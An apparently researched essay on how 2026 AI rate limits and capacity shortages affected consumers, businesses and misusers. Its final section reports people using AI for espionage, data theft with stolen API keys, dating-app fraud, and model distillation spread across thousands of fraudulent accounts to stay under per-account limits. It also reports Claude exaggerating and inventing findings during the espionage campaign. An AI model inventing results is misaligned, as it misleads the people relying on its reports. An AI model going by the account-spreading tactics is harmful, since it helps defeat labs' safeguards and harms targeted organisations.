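| None | 25 August | ChatGPT Plus subscribers | Five-hour limit on Work and Codex | To spread the load and help new users | No end announced |
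| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | 3 September | Everyone outside a limited set of organisations | Staged release | None in OpenAI's notes | By 9 September, within six days |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | 10 September | New customers for the $200 plan | Sign-ups and upgrades paused | The plan strained capacity most | Probably 29 September, after 19 days, at first with a smaller allowance |
| GPT-6.2, 17 November | 26 November | Paying ChatGPT subscribers | The same work used more of the allowance | Correction of a billing mistake | No end announced |

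The limits with a known or probable end lasted between six days and about six weeks. A security team could fix some urgent faults in that time, but a legislature or school system could hardly do anything. The other limits have no end date and now look like ordinary terms of sale. They may reduce a model's use for months, but they don't give anyone a fixed adjustment period to plan around.

None of the companies has published how much use its limits prevented. A 19-day pause might have turned away a few thousand people or several hundred thousand, and many of them may have bought a cheaper plan or gone to a competitor. The dates show how long each delay lasted for the people it held back, but not how it affected the model's total use.

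### Were these casual users?

The September pause turned away customers who planned to do a lot of work. OpenAI described Plus as a plan for lighter use and the $200 plan as one for demanding work that runs continuously, even on several projects at once. People who want that much from an AI model are unlikely to be casual users.

The August limit fits the label better, since Sottiaux called Plus subscribers "relatively casual and new users". But "casual" can mean infrequent or unimportant use, and the casual-use argument depends on the second meaning. Someone who rarely uses a model can still use it for something important. In OpenAI's *Codex Rate Limits Discussion Thread*, one Plus subscriber described doing only a few tasks a month and complained that the five-hour limit now stopped them from finishing a task. This is a single forum complaint, so it can't show how common the problem is.

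The tightest limits applied to Codex, Work, Claude Code and Fable, which people use for programming and other long tasks. Agents use far more tokens than chats, so they reach any cap based on computing power first. This suggests that professional developers were often among the people who hit the caps, although neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published those users' occupations.

The limits mostly didn't affect light chat. OpenAI exempted Instant conversations from the planned shared allowance, and it added Astra to voice chat the day before it stopped selling the $200 plan. Casual users could talk to ChatGPT as much as before, but usually with a weaker model, because their plans often didn't include the strongest one in chat. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, Plus subscribers had Astra in Work and Codex, but only Pro, Business and Enterprise customers had the Astra-based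 model in ordinary chat.

The limits therefore fell mainly on consumer plans, which supports part of the casual-use argument, but the argument is wrong that everyone on those plans is a casual user. Independent programmers and small firms also buy them, and the limits slowed some of their work. Under the smoothing argument, this counts as a real delay, at least for people who couldn't pay for more.

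Many users could pay to keep working after they reached a limit. A Pro subscriber can pay for Fable with credits, and a Plus subscriber can buy more Codex use in the middle of a task. A developer whose work earns more than the credits cost has little reason to stop when the included allowance runs out. Verified subscribers to Ultra, Anthropic's top plan, have a weekly limit but no five-hour limit.

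## Can large customers buy their way past the limits?

Large customers can buy far more capacity than any subscription includes, and can buy it in advance. This works well for a model they already use but less well in the first days of a new one, because OpenAI sells reserved capacity for one named model at a time.

### From an ordinary account to reserved capacity

A business usually starts with an ordinary API account, whose limits Anthropic and OpenAI raise as the customer spends more. The highest standard tier is big enough for a sizeable company. Suppose 1,000 programmers each give a coding agent 30 instructions a day with Claude Fable 5.2, spread evenly over eight hours, and each instruction uses the average number of tokens that Zhu and colleagues recorded. They would send about 88 million input tokens a minute. If 95.7% of those come from the cache, only about 3.8 million count towards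 Anthropic's limit of 4 million a minute on the top standard tier.

The spending cap stops the company much sooner. At Fable 5.2's prices, each instruction costs about $1.75, so the company spends $52,500 a day and reaches the tier's monthly cap of $200,000 on the fourth day. It then needs a higher cap or a negotiated contract, even though its traffic fits within the per-minute limits.

Paying for OpenAI's fast mode doesn't raise a customer's rate limits. It buys faster responses and guaranteed 99.9% uptime, at a price of $16 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra. However, OpenAI may process some requests at standard speed if a customer's traffic grows too suddenly. OpenAI guarantees a minimum speed for GPT-5.6 Sol and most older models, but not for any GPT-6 model.

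Large customers that want more throughput have to reserve it. OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* describes the older way to do this, which OpenAI offers to enterprises for models released before GPT-5.6. The customer buys units of throughput for at least 30 days, and OpenAI adds them to the customer's ordinary rate limits. One unit of GPT-5.5 allows 50,000 tokens a minute, with each output token counting as several input tokens. It costs $750 a day, so the smallest purchase is $22,500.

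OpenAI gives this traffic priority and guarantees 99.9% uptime. A customer who uses a unit's full capacity around the clock pays about $10.40 per million input tokens, ignoring caching, compared with $12.50 in fast mode. The customer also pays for unused capacity, so they save money over fast mode only if they use more than 83% of the unit's capacity.

For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI sells reservations in dollars per minute. OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* gives the example of a customer who reserves $2 a minute of GPT-5.6 and uses $2.75 in one minute. The reservation covers $2, and the customer pays the normal rate for the other 75 cents. This reservation costs $2,880 a day. The reserved capacity is in addition to ordinary rate limits and stays available at peak times. The customer can use it for standard or fast requests but not for OpenAI's Batch and Flex processing.

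### Commitments of one to three years

In May 2026 OpenAI began selling much longer commitments, called Guaranteed Capacity. Quartz reported that customers could sign up for one, two or three years, with larger discounts for longer terms. Curry (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Turns AI’s Capacity Crunch Into a New Enterprise Offering* that OpenAI would serve customers in the order they applied until it ran out of capacity to sell. The application form included an option for more than 1 billion tokens a minute.

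Such contracts also help OpenAI, because labs often have to buy computing power before they know the demand for it, as Axios explained. Suppliers were also asking for longer commitments. The cloud company CoreWeave had started to require three-year contracts from smaller customers who could previously sign for one year, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. If OpenAI's own customers commit for three years, OpenAI takes less risk when it makes a three-year commitment to a supplier.

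Over a few years, Guaranteed Capacity could therefore increase the total supply of chips. But in the first weeks after a launch, OpenAI has only the chips already installed, so each reservation leaves fewer for everyone else. Altman said OpenAI would keep enough capacity for ChatGPT and Codex.

Businesses can also buy access to models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. These clouds sell provisioned throughput, a fixed amount of a model's capacity for an agreed period. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) found that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through Amazon and Google, up from 11% in 2023. A business with accounts at both Anthropic and a cloud has two sets of limits, but both accounts may depend on the same chips, because Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads".

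### The first day of a new model

A customer who had reserved GPT-5.6 capacity in August did not automatically have GPT-6 Astra capacity in September. They needed a new reservation, or a contract that let them move the old one. Scale Tier is even more specific, because each purchase covers a single snapshot, a fixed version of a model, for at least 30 days. OpenAI says it may add models to Scale Tier depending on customer interest, but that doesn't guarantee they will be available there at launch.

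OpenAI's Guaranteed Capacity programme probably lets customers move to newer models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 in the six months after announcing it, so few companies would want to commit to one model for three years. But neither Quartz nor Curry mentions a right to use new models on the day they launch.

Reserving capacity also doesn't oblige a lab to release a model to everyone at once. During Astra's staged release, businesses outside the first group had to wait, no matter how much they were willing to pay. Claude Fable 5, by contrast, was available to API customers from the first day without a reservation.

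On the first day, most businesses therefore depend on the new model's standard limits, which can be lower than those they are used to. For example, a company on Anthropic's lowest standard tier that moves all its work from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 may hit a limit it never reached before.

Even a reservation that covers the new model protects only the amount the customer expected to need. In an invented example, a lab can serve 100 units of use a day. Customers with reservations normally use the 30 units they have reserved, and everyone else uses 60. Then the lab releases a new model and everyone wants twice as much. The customers with reservations get their 30 units first. That leaves 70 units to meet requests for another 150, with 30 requested by these customers and 120 by everyone else. If the lab fills the same share of both groups' remaining requests, customers with reservations get 44 of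 the 60 units they want, or 73%, and everyone else gets 56 of 120, or 47%.

| Way to get capacity | What the customer gets | What the customer does not get | Use of a new model on its first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher standard API tier | More tokens a minute and a higher spending cap | A guarantee at busy times | Yes, if the lab releases it to all API customers that day |
| Fast mode | Quicker answers and 99.9% uptime | Higher rate limits | Only if OpenAI offers fast mode for it |
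| Scale Tier | Extra throughput for at least 30 days, with priority | Freedom to switch models | No, unless OpenAI sells units for it at launch |
| Reserved Tier | Extra throughput, even at peak times | Reserved capacity for other models | Needs its own reservation or a right to transfer |
| Guaranteed Capacity | Capacity for one to three years | Flexibility to leave early at no cost | Depends on the contract |

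The guarantees are also limited because a customer promised 99.9% uptime is usually entitled to a refund when the service fails, but still has unfinished work.

### Business use grew during the shortage

OpenAI's API traffic rose 2.5-fold in about half a year, reaching 15 billion tokens a minute by late March 2026, in the middle of the shortage. At the rate Epoch AI estimated, the world's AI computing capacity would have grown only about 1.8-fold in that time. OpenAI may have filled the gap by moving chips from other products, running its models more efficiently or serving more tokens from the cache.

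A customer who reserved 1 billion tokens a minute would have accounted for about 7% of all this traffic. That would cover roughly 700 coding instructions a minute, at the average size Zhu and colleagues recorded. At Scale Tier's price for GPT-5.5, it would cost at least $15 million a day without caching. Caching and long-term discounts would greatly reduce the bill, but very few companies could use or afford this much. The form shows only what OpenAI was willing to discuss, and Curry noted that nobody outside the company knew how much capacity it was offering.

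The best evidence on who pays for this kind of use is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before going public. Reuters, which saw a confidential version in September, reported that about $3.8 billion of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from metered use, where customers pay for what they consume, and $789 million came from subscriptions. In the first nine months of 2026, metered use brought in $26.3 billion and subscriptions $6.9 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra.

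Customer size is a better guide than billing method, since students with API accounts also pay by the token and businesses also buy subscriptions through the Team plan. The Indian Express reported that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, compared with more than 950 a year earlier. According to Sacra, they provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. The other 40 million or so customers averaged about $230.

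Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* adds that about 250 customers brought in at least $10 million each and that more than half of the Fortune 500 were spending at least $100,000 a year. Anthropic also reported a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much, even counting those who had cut their spending or left.

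Some of this growth came in the worst months of the shortage. In February, Anthropic had more than 500 business customers each spending at a rate of over $1 million a year, and less than two months later it had more than 1,000. Its total revenue rose 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, when it still had to ration subscribers' usage.

Large customers clearly used much more despite the shortage, but their use might have grown faster with more chips. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The prospectus doesn't divide the unmet demand between businesses and subscribers, and the quarterly figures don't isolate launch weeks, when the limits should matter most.

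By autumn the shortage seems to have eased for customers who paid by use. Anthropic lowered its prices and estimated that this reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A company that has to turn away many of these customers has little reason to charge them less unless competitors force it to, and OpenAI was cutting its API prices aggressively. Anthropic also spent more on short-term computing power in the third quarter, buying about $5 billion of capacity at higher prices than in its long-term contracts.

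Metered customers help pay for such purchases, because their bills rise with their use. A flat-rate subscriber who uses more adds to the company's costs but not its revenue. When chips are short, a lab therefore has a financial reason to serve metered customers first, even if none has a formal right to priority.

The largest customers have extra bargaining power. Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and the five largest provided about 25% in the first nine months of 2026. Reuters reported that many of the biggest had no long-term contract, so they could leave if the service disappointed them. Anthropic became less dependent on its largest customers during 2026, as the share of revenue from customers outside the top five rose from 64% in the first quarter to 79% in the third.

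### When money was not enough

An outage stops companies with large contracts as well as students on monthly plans. Claude's API was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, The Decoder reported, which means it was down for almost 23 hours. Established cloud providers usually meet a standard of 99.99%, which would have meant about 13 minutes of downtime over the same period.

Retool switched to OpenAI because of Claude's outages, which Tech Brew reported had also driven other enterprise clients to competitors. But an outage rate of about 1% makes a service unreliable without reducing its total use much. A company that runs live customer service on Claude can't wait for an outage to end, though one that can retry its requests an hour later may lose almost nothing.

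Meta's experience with Google suggests that big companies can be throttled too. Google reportedly limited Meta's use of its Gemini models because demand had strained Google's capacity, and this delayed some of Meta's projects (Curry, 2026, *Google Limits Meta’s Gemini Access as AI Demand Surges*). Meta is one of the richest companies in the world, so it could presumably have paid more.

A customer this large can create its own shortage, because when a customer with 7% of the traffic doubles its use, the provider needs many more chips. Google also needs chips for its own work. Curry noted in his article on Guaranteed Capacity that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said its cloud business could earn far more if Google didn't keep some of the capacity for itself. Meta also builds competing models, which could make Google less keen to help, though the reported reason was a lack of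 capacity.

Large customers can buy less computing capacity when suppliers need the chips for themselves. Anthropic has had similar trouble as a buyer. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reported that the company was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which increasingly saw it as a competitor.

Less famous companies also hit limits. In November 2026 the analyst Nick Patience published results from a survey by the research firm Futurum. Rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked work in the previous 30 days at 62% of the companies that used Claude, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini.

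This survey is the best evidence against the claim that limits hardly affect businesses. It doesn't measure how much work companies lost, because one that waited five minutes counts the same as one that lost a week. It also combines API limits with plan allowances, so it may group a firm with ten Team seats with a bank that has a reserved contract. The large difference between Claude and Gemini suggests that the choice of supplier matters a lot.

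Some businesses encounter limits because they buy from an intermediary. On 10 April, GitHub announced new caps for Copilot, its coding assistant, citing rapid growth and intensive use. Users who reached the caps had to wait or choose another model. The coding tool Windsurf had introduced daily and weekly quotas in March, with extra use available at API prices. An employee may therefore reach a cap even when the lab would sell the employer more tokens.

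### When the budget runs out first

Many companies restrict their own staff's AI use before a lab does. 404 Media's *Companies are throttling employees AI use because its too expensive* describes leaked chats, emails and internal dashboards covering half a dozen companies, including Adobe, Amazon and Atlassian. One company's spending on AI had tripled to more than $15 million a month. Adobe was ending unlimited access to Claude, and some companies had barred staff from using certain models.

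Microsoft cancelled most of its Claude Code licences, partly because of cost, according to Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reported that Microsoft and Meta had spent billions on Anthropic's technology before they began steering staff towards their own tools.

An AI consultant told Axios that a client had spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month because it forgot to limit its employees' use. If this is true, a customer could buy that much during the shortage without Anthropic stopping it. But the claim needs better evidence. It comes from one person, who didn't name the client, and it would mean that one company provided between an eighth and a third of Anthropic's typical monthly revenue, which averaged about $1.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $3.9 billion in the second.

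A customer's budget can slow a model's spread just as a rate limit can, but the customer decides when to raise it, regardless of the lab's supply of chips. The customer can do so on the first day if it thinks the new model is worth the money, or keep the budget fixed for a year.

### Which businesses come close to unthrottled use?

It is fair to call a large company "almost unthrottled" if it runs planned work on an established model and has reserved enough capacity for it. The description is also roughly right for a company whose needs fit within a high API tier, provided it can tolerate some outages. Neither company has to wait for a weekly reset, as subscribers do when they reach their limit, and both can buy more capacity when they need it.

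Large customers can less easily buy their way past the limits at a launch. A company that wants to move all its work to the new model in the first week may need to reserve new capacity, and it may face lower limits on that model and a cap on how quickly its traffic can grow. If the lab has released the model to all API customers, the company can still test it at once and use it for its most valuable tasks, so the launch limit delays large-scale use more than first use. The very largest buyers can face longer delays, as Meta did, because they want more capacity than a supplier can spare.

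Small firms face limits much closer to those on consumers. Anthropic moved both standard Team seats and the Pro plan to usage credits for Fable. A firm with ten programmers could open an API account instead, but at the pace in the earlier example they would spend $525 a day on Fable 5.2, more than the monthly spending cap on Anthropic's lowest standard tier.

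## Would businesses move faster without limits?

A launch limit can slow a business down only if the business is otherwise ready to use the new model. Many businesses first have to test the model, connect it to their software and records, train staff and settle who is liable for its mistakes, and some must reorganise departments before they gain much. If this takes months, the economic effects will arrive gradually whether or not a lab rations the model for a few weeks.

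### When preparation hides a limit

Suppose a bank needs 12 weeks to check a new model before its staff may use it, and the launch limit lasts three weeks. Testing takes relatively few requests, so the bank can start on release day. The limit ends nine weeks before the bank needs the model in bulk, so removing it would not help the bank. But if the limit shuts the bank out, as a staged release can, the bank starts and finishes three weeks late. A software firm that needs only a day to switch models would lose most of the three weeks in either case.

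The best-known argument that most of the economy resembles the bank is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from diffusion, the spread of those products through the economy. They expect diffusion to take decades because people, organisations and laws change slowly, even though methods can improve within months. Their comparison is with electricity, where factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned their factories around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect caution to slow the use of AI wherever mistakes could do serious harm.

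### Ten months to double output

One software company provides a near test of working without limits. It paid for AI coding tools without capping seats or tokens, and in June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) counts pull requests from 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Pull requests are proposed code changes that someone normally reviews before merging them into the program.

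The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The increase took ten months. Another comparison tracked each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. On the strictest estimate, AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. About 12% came as soon as a developer started, and the rest came with practice. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

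Human review became a bottleneck. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Within months, the company got around much of this bottleneck by having people check less and software check more. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

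Anthropic released three new models during the study, and the company studied took months to adopt each one. That is far longer than a typical launch limit lasts, even though its developers had a generous budget and a boss who wanted speed. They could still have run into outages or Anthropic's own API limits, which no employer can remove.

### More code but few more products

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces,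 the number of new apps rose, but ratings and download counts suggest that people did not download more new apps overall or spend more time on them.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the human work that remains at each later stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for people's time. A standard formula with this elasticity shows what follows for launch limits. If both inputs have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, finished output is

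*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the amount of code and *H* the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it. All three equal 1 before the team uses AI. If *H* stays at 1, doubling the code raises finished output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and no amount of code can raise it further.

Now suppose the team's current model already triples the amount of code the team writes, and a new model would double that. Finished output would rise from 1.245 to 1.258, or about 1%. A launch limit that kept the team on the old model would prevent only this 1% gain. The gain would be larger if the team spent the time it saved on reviewing, or if the new model could do some of the reviewing.

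The data cover little of the software that companies write for their own use, and Demirer and colleagues warn that other industries may differ. They also found that the effects on developers followed the timing of major model launches, so new models change what developers do fairly soon after launch.

### How quickly companies adopt AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a national sample of businesses whether they use AI. The share that do rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in late September and early October 2026, or about 0.16 percentage points a week, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. At that pace, halting adoption completely for 19 days, the length of OpenAI's pause on its $200 plan, would have left the share about 0.4 points lower. Adoption is higher among large firms, at 40.7% of those with at least 250 employees, according to a chart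 averaging six surveys in Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

Businesses also adopted AI about as fast as they had planned to. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using it within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's report on a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper. The worst months of the compute shortage fell in between. If limits had kept many firms out, adoption should have fallen short of the forecast.

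The timing slightly supports the opposite view. The share stayed between 17% and 20% from December to early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It grew roughly twice as fast over the next five months, after Anthropic had loosened its limits. But the labs also released much better models in those months, which could explain the faster growth just as well.

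A yes-or-no question about AI use doesn't measure how much a company uses it, and a launch limit affects the amount of use more than the number of users. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to measuring the amount. It found that 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Smaller customers face tighter limits, but they also have less money and fewer specialists, and the survey cannot separate these causes.

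Many businesses also use AI without depending on it. In a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 US small businesses from the bank's training programme, 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations (*The Tribune*, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Nine in ten saw no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years, and the executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Someone who uses a chatbot that little will rarely reach a cap. The survey came out before the summer's new models, so it may understate AI's current effects.

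### The case for faster change

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity fits a company's first adoption of AI better than its later upgrades. A factory owner had to rebuild the factory once, but could then easily replace a motor with a better one. Similarly, a company that already runs its work through a model's API may be able to move to the next model by changing a setting and repeating its tests. Launch limits matter most to these companies, but surveys of the whole economy mostly cover companies that don't work this way.

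AI may also make its own adoption easier. A model like Astra can operate a computer, so a company can use it with old software without waiting for programmers to connect the two. Staff don't always have to wait for permission either. In the Goldman Sachs survey, about 74% of the small-business owners who used AI had no formal policy on how employees should use it, so liability worries had not led most of these firms to write rules.

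Programmers can increase their use of computing power within one season, so a cap on that power could prevent that increase. Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* reported that monthly commits rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion. This rise doesn't show that businesses produced twice as much, because commits are among the measures that grow much faster than finished products.

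*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, adds some evidence that businesses would move faster without limits. Compared with their own weeks without the tools, engineers merged more pull requests in weeks when they used them on more days. A cap that took away two days of use might therefore reduce the week's output. But engineers with more work to do may both use the tools more often and finish more changes, so the cap could reduce output by less than the difference between those weeks.

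### What happens when access disappears

No published study seems to isolate the effect of a launch limit, or any change in a usage quota, on a company's output. The closest evidence comes from sudden losses of access.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used Claude Fable 5's 19-day suspension in June to compare 297 developers who had used Fable in its first three days with 8,908 who used the older Claude Opus 4.8 and never Fable. Access to Fable raised the share of pull requests that developers merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect could have been zero. The Fable users also did not slow down when they lost access. They opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

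When Fable was suspended, most of these developers fell back on Opus 4.8, as people often do when they reach a cap on the newest model. Hua suspects that developers mainly give agents tasks the older model can already do. These developers had also switched to Fable very quickly, naming it in 82% of their pull requests during its first three days. That share fell to under 1% during the suspension and recovered to only 27% after Fable returned, perhaps partly because of Anthropic's new cap.

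The result is weaker than it looks because, before Fable came out, these developers were already merging about 93% of their pull requests within a week, which left little room for the share to rise. In a sample, 95% of merges were made by the developer who wrote the change, so a merge shows only that the author was satisfied with the code. The data also can't show whether Fable saved time or made a difficult project possible.

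Losing AI altogether seems to reduce productivity more than losing the best model. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared GitHub users in Italy with those in France and Portugal, 88,022 in total, and found that the ban cut productivity by 6.4%. Over four weeks, this equals a little under two days of output. An earlier study, which covered only the four days before and after the ban began, found no significant overall effect. Bonabi and colleagues argue that software projects move too slowly for an effect to appear in such a short period.

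A few hours can matter in financial markets, because a trader who wants to act on this morning's news can't wait until tomorrow, as a programmer finishing a task can. Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025) quotes the abstract of a study that found significantly lower stock trading during ChatGPT outages, especially in companies with fresh news.

A hard cap can also stop an agent from finishing anything. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), the weaker of two models repaired 11.1% of software faults without a cap but none in 108 capped runs, because each of those runs used up its budget first. The experiment used small repair tasks and openly available models. A subscriber whose allowance refills after five hours can often resume the job, so a launch limit usually does less damage.

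### Which effects would have come sooner?

Nobody has measured these delays directly, but the dates of the limits show the delays' maximum possible length. The estimates below combine those dates with evidence on how quickly businesses can put a model to use.

| Use of a new model | Main obstacle | How much sooner without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Routine coding at a firm that already uses agents | Review and release | Hours or days for single tasks, hardly at all for finished products |
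| Work that only the new model can do, at a firm ready to switch | Access | Up to six days for Astra's staged release, and at most 19 days for a small firm that needed the $200 plan |
| A product that runs on the model and is gaining customers fast | Capacity | As long as the shortage lasts, unless a rival's model is good enough |
| Trading on news and other urgent work | Access at that moment | Hours or days, though the opportunity may be gone by then |
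| First use of AI across a large organisation | Testing, training and reorganisation | Not at all if it can test during the limit, otherwise up to the limit's full length |

A short limit could have a longer effect if it kept people from learning to use the model. In the company that He and colleagues studied, the estimated gain grew from 1.55 times the original output after six months of use to 1.99 times after nine. At that rate, a developer who started 19 days late would lose about 9% of their original output during those months. Someone who practised on an older model in the meantime would probably lose much less.

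If every release came with a three-week limit, businesses ready to switch at once would adopt each new model three weeks late. That delay would not grow from one release to the next, so they would upgrade as often as they would without limits.

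## Do rate limits hold back well-funded misusers?

Criminals and spies can't easily sign a contract for reserved capacity, but they can use many accounts at once or use someone else's. How much a rate limit slows them depends partly on how heavily their plan relies on the model.

### Harms of volume and harms of few successes

Some harms, such as spam, grow with the amount of use. A fraudster who sends twice as many messages reaches about twice as many victims, and a company that copies a rival's model learns more from a million answers than from a thousand. Other harms need only a few successes, such as one break-in at a ministry or one workable design for a weapon.

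If a cap halves a misuser's requests, mass fraud falls by about half. An intruder, however, needs only one success. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts, each with probability *p* of success, is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5%, cutting 100 attempts to 50 lowers that chance only from 99.4% to 92.3%. The cap works much better against someone with poor odds and little time. If *p* is 1%, cutting 20 attempts to 10 lowers the chance from 18.2% to 9.6%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a team that fails against a well-defended target will probably fail again, but the calculation shows why a cap hinders an amateur more than an intelligence service.

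It also assumes that the cap reduces the misuser's total use. If each account may make *c* requests a day, someone with *N* accounts can make *N* × *c*. If the lab halves *c*, a misuser who can double *N* can still make as many requests as before.

### Break-ins that needed little use

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Claude Code did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

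At its peak the campaign made several requests a second. No person could work that fast, but five requests a second is only 300 a minute, far below the current cap on even Anthropic's lowest standard API tier. In one sequence Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. A cap that halved Claude's speed would have stretched four hours to eight, which would have mattered little to spies who seem to have passed their access to other teams for long-term use. Claude also exaggerated and sometimes invented findings, so people had to check the results, which slowed the group regardless of rate limits.

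Speed matters more to thieves who want to finish before the victim notices. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment to keep it private. In one case, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A five-hour wait for a new allowance partway through might have saved the victim.

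But the affiliates also stole companies' API keys, the passwords that connect software to a model, and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A thief who uses a company's key gets that company's rate limits, and the company pays the bill. A lab that gives business customers priority at a launch may therefore give it to whoever has stolen their keys.

Scientific misuse can require even less use of a model. A scientist who bought access from an unauthorised reseller used Claude Opus 5 for about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientist meant any harm, and the research could help medicine as well as weapons programmes. Few launch limits would stop someone who needs the model for only an hour.

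Fraud requires far more use, but it can still fit within ordinary API limits. A Chinese app company used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, during the spring shortage, these characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. That averages 117 messages a minute, well below the request limit for a single API account.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

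The largest documented misuse is the unauthorised distillation of another lab's model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

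By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Lawfare, a website on law and security, had reported an earlier count of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, taken from a letter Anthropic sent to US lawmakers. The periods overlap, so the two counts can't be added together.

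Dividing the exchanges by the accounts shows how little each account had to do.

| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | One day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
| Alibaba, spring | 45 days | 28.8 million | About 25,000 | About 26 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
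| Moonshot, requests from its own customers | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

Six requests a day is light use even for someone who only chats. If Moonshot's accounts shared its traffic evenly, Anthropic would have had to cap every account at three requests a day to halve that traffic, and ordinary customers would have left long before the cap got that low. Even Alibaba's peak of 860 requests a day is less than one a minute.

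These companies also switched to new models quickly. When Anthropic released a model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Few legitimate businesses move that fast, though the keenest programmers do, such as the early Fable users in Hua's study. So the first weeks after a release, when launch limits apply, are valuable to copiers too.

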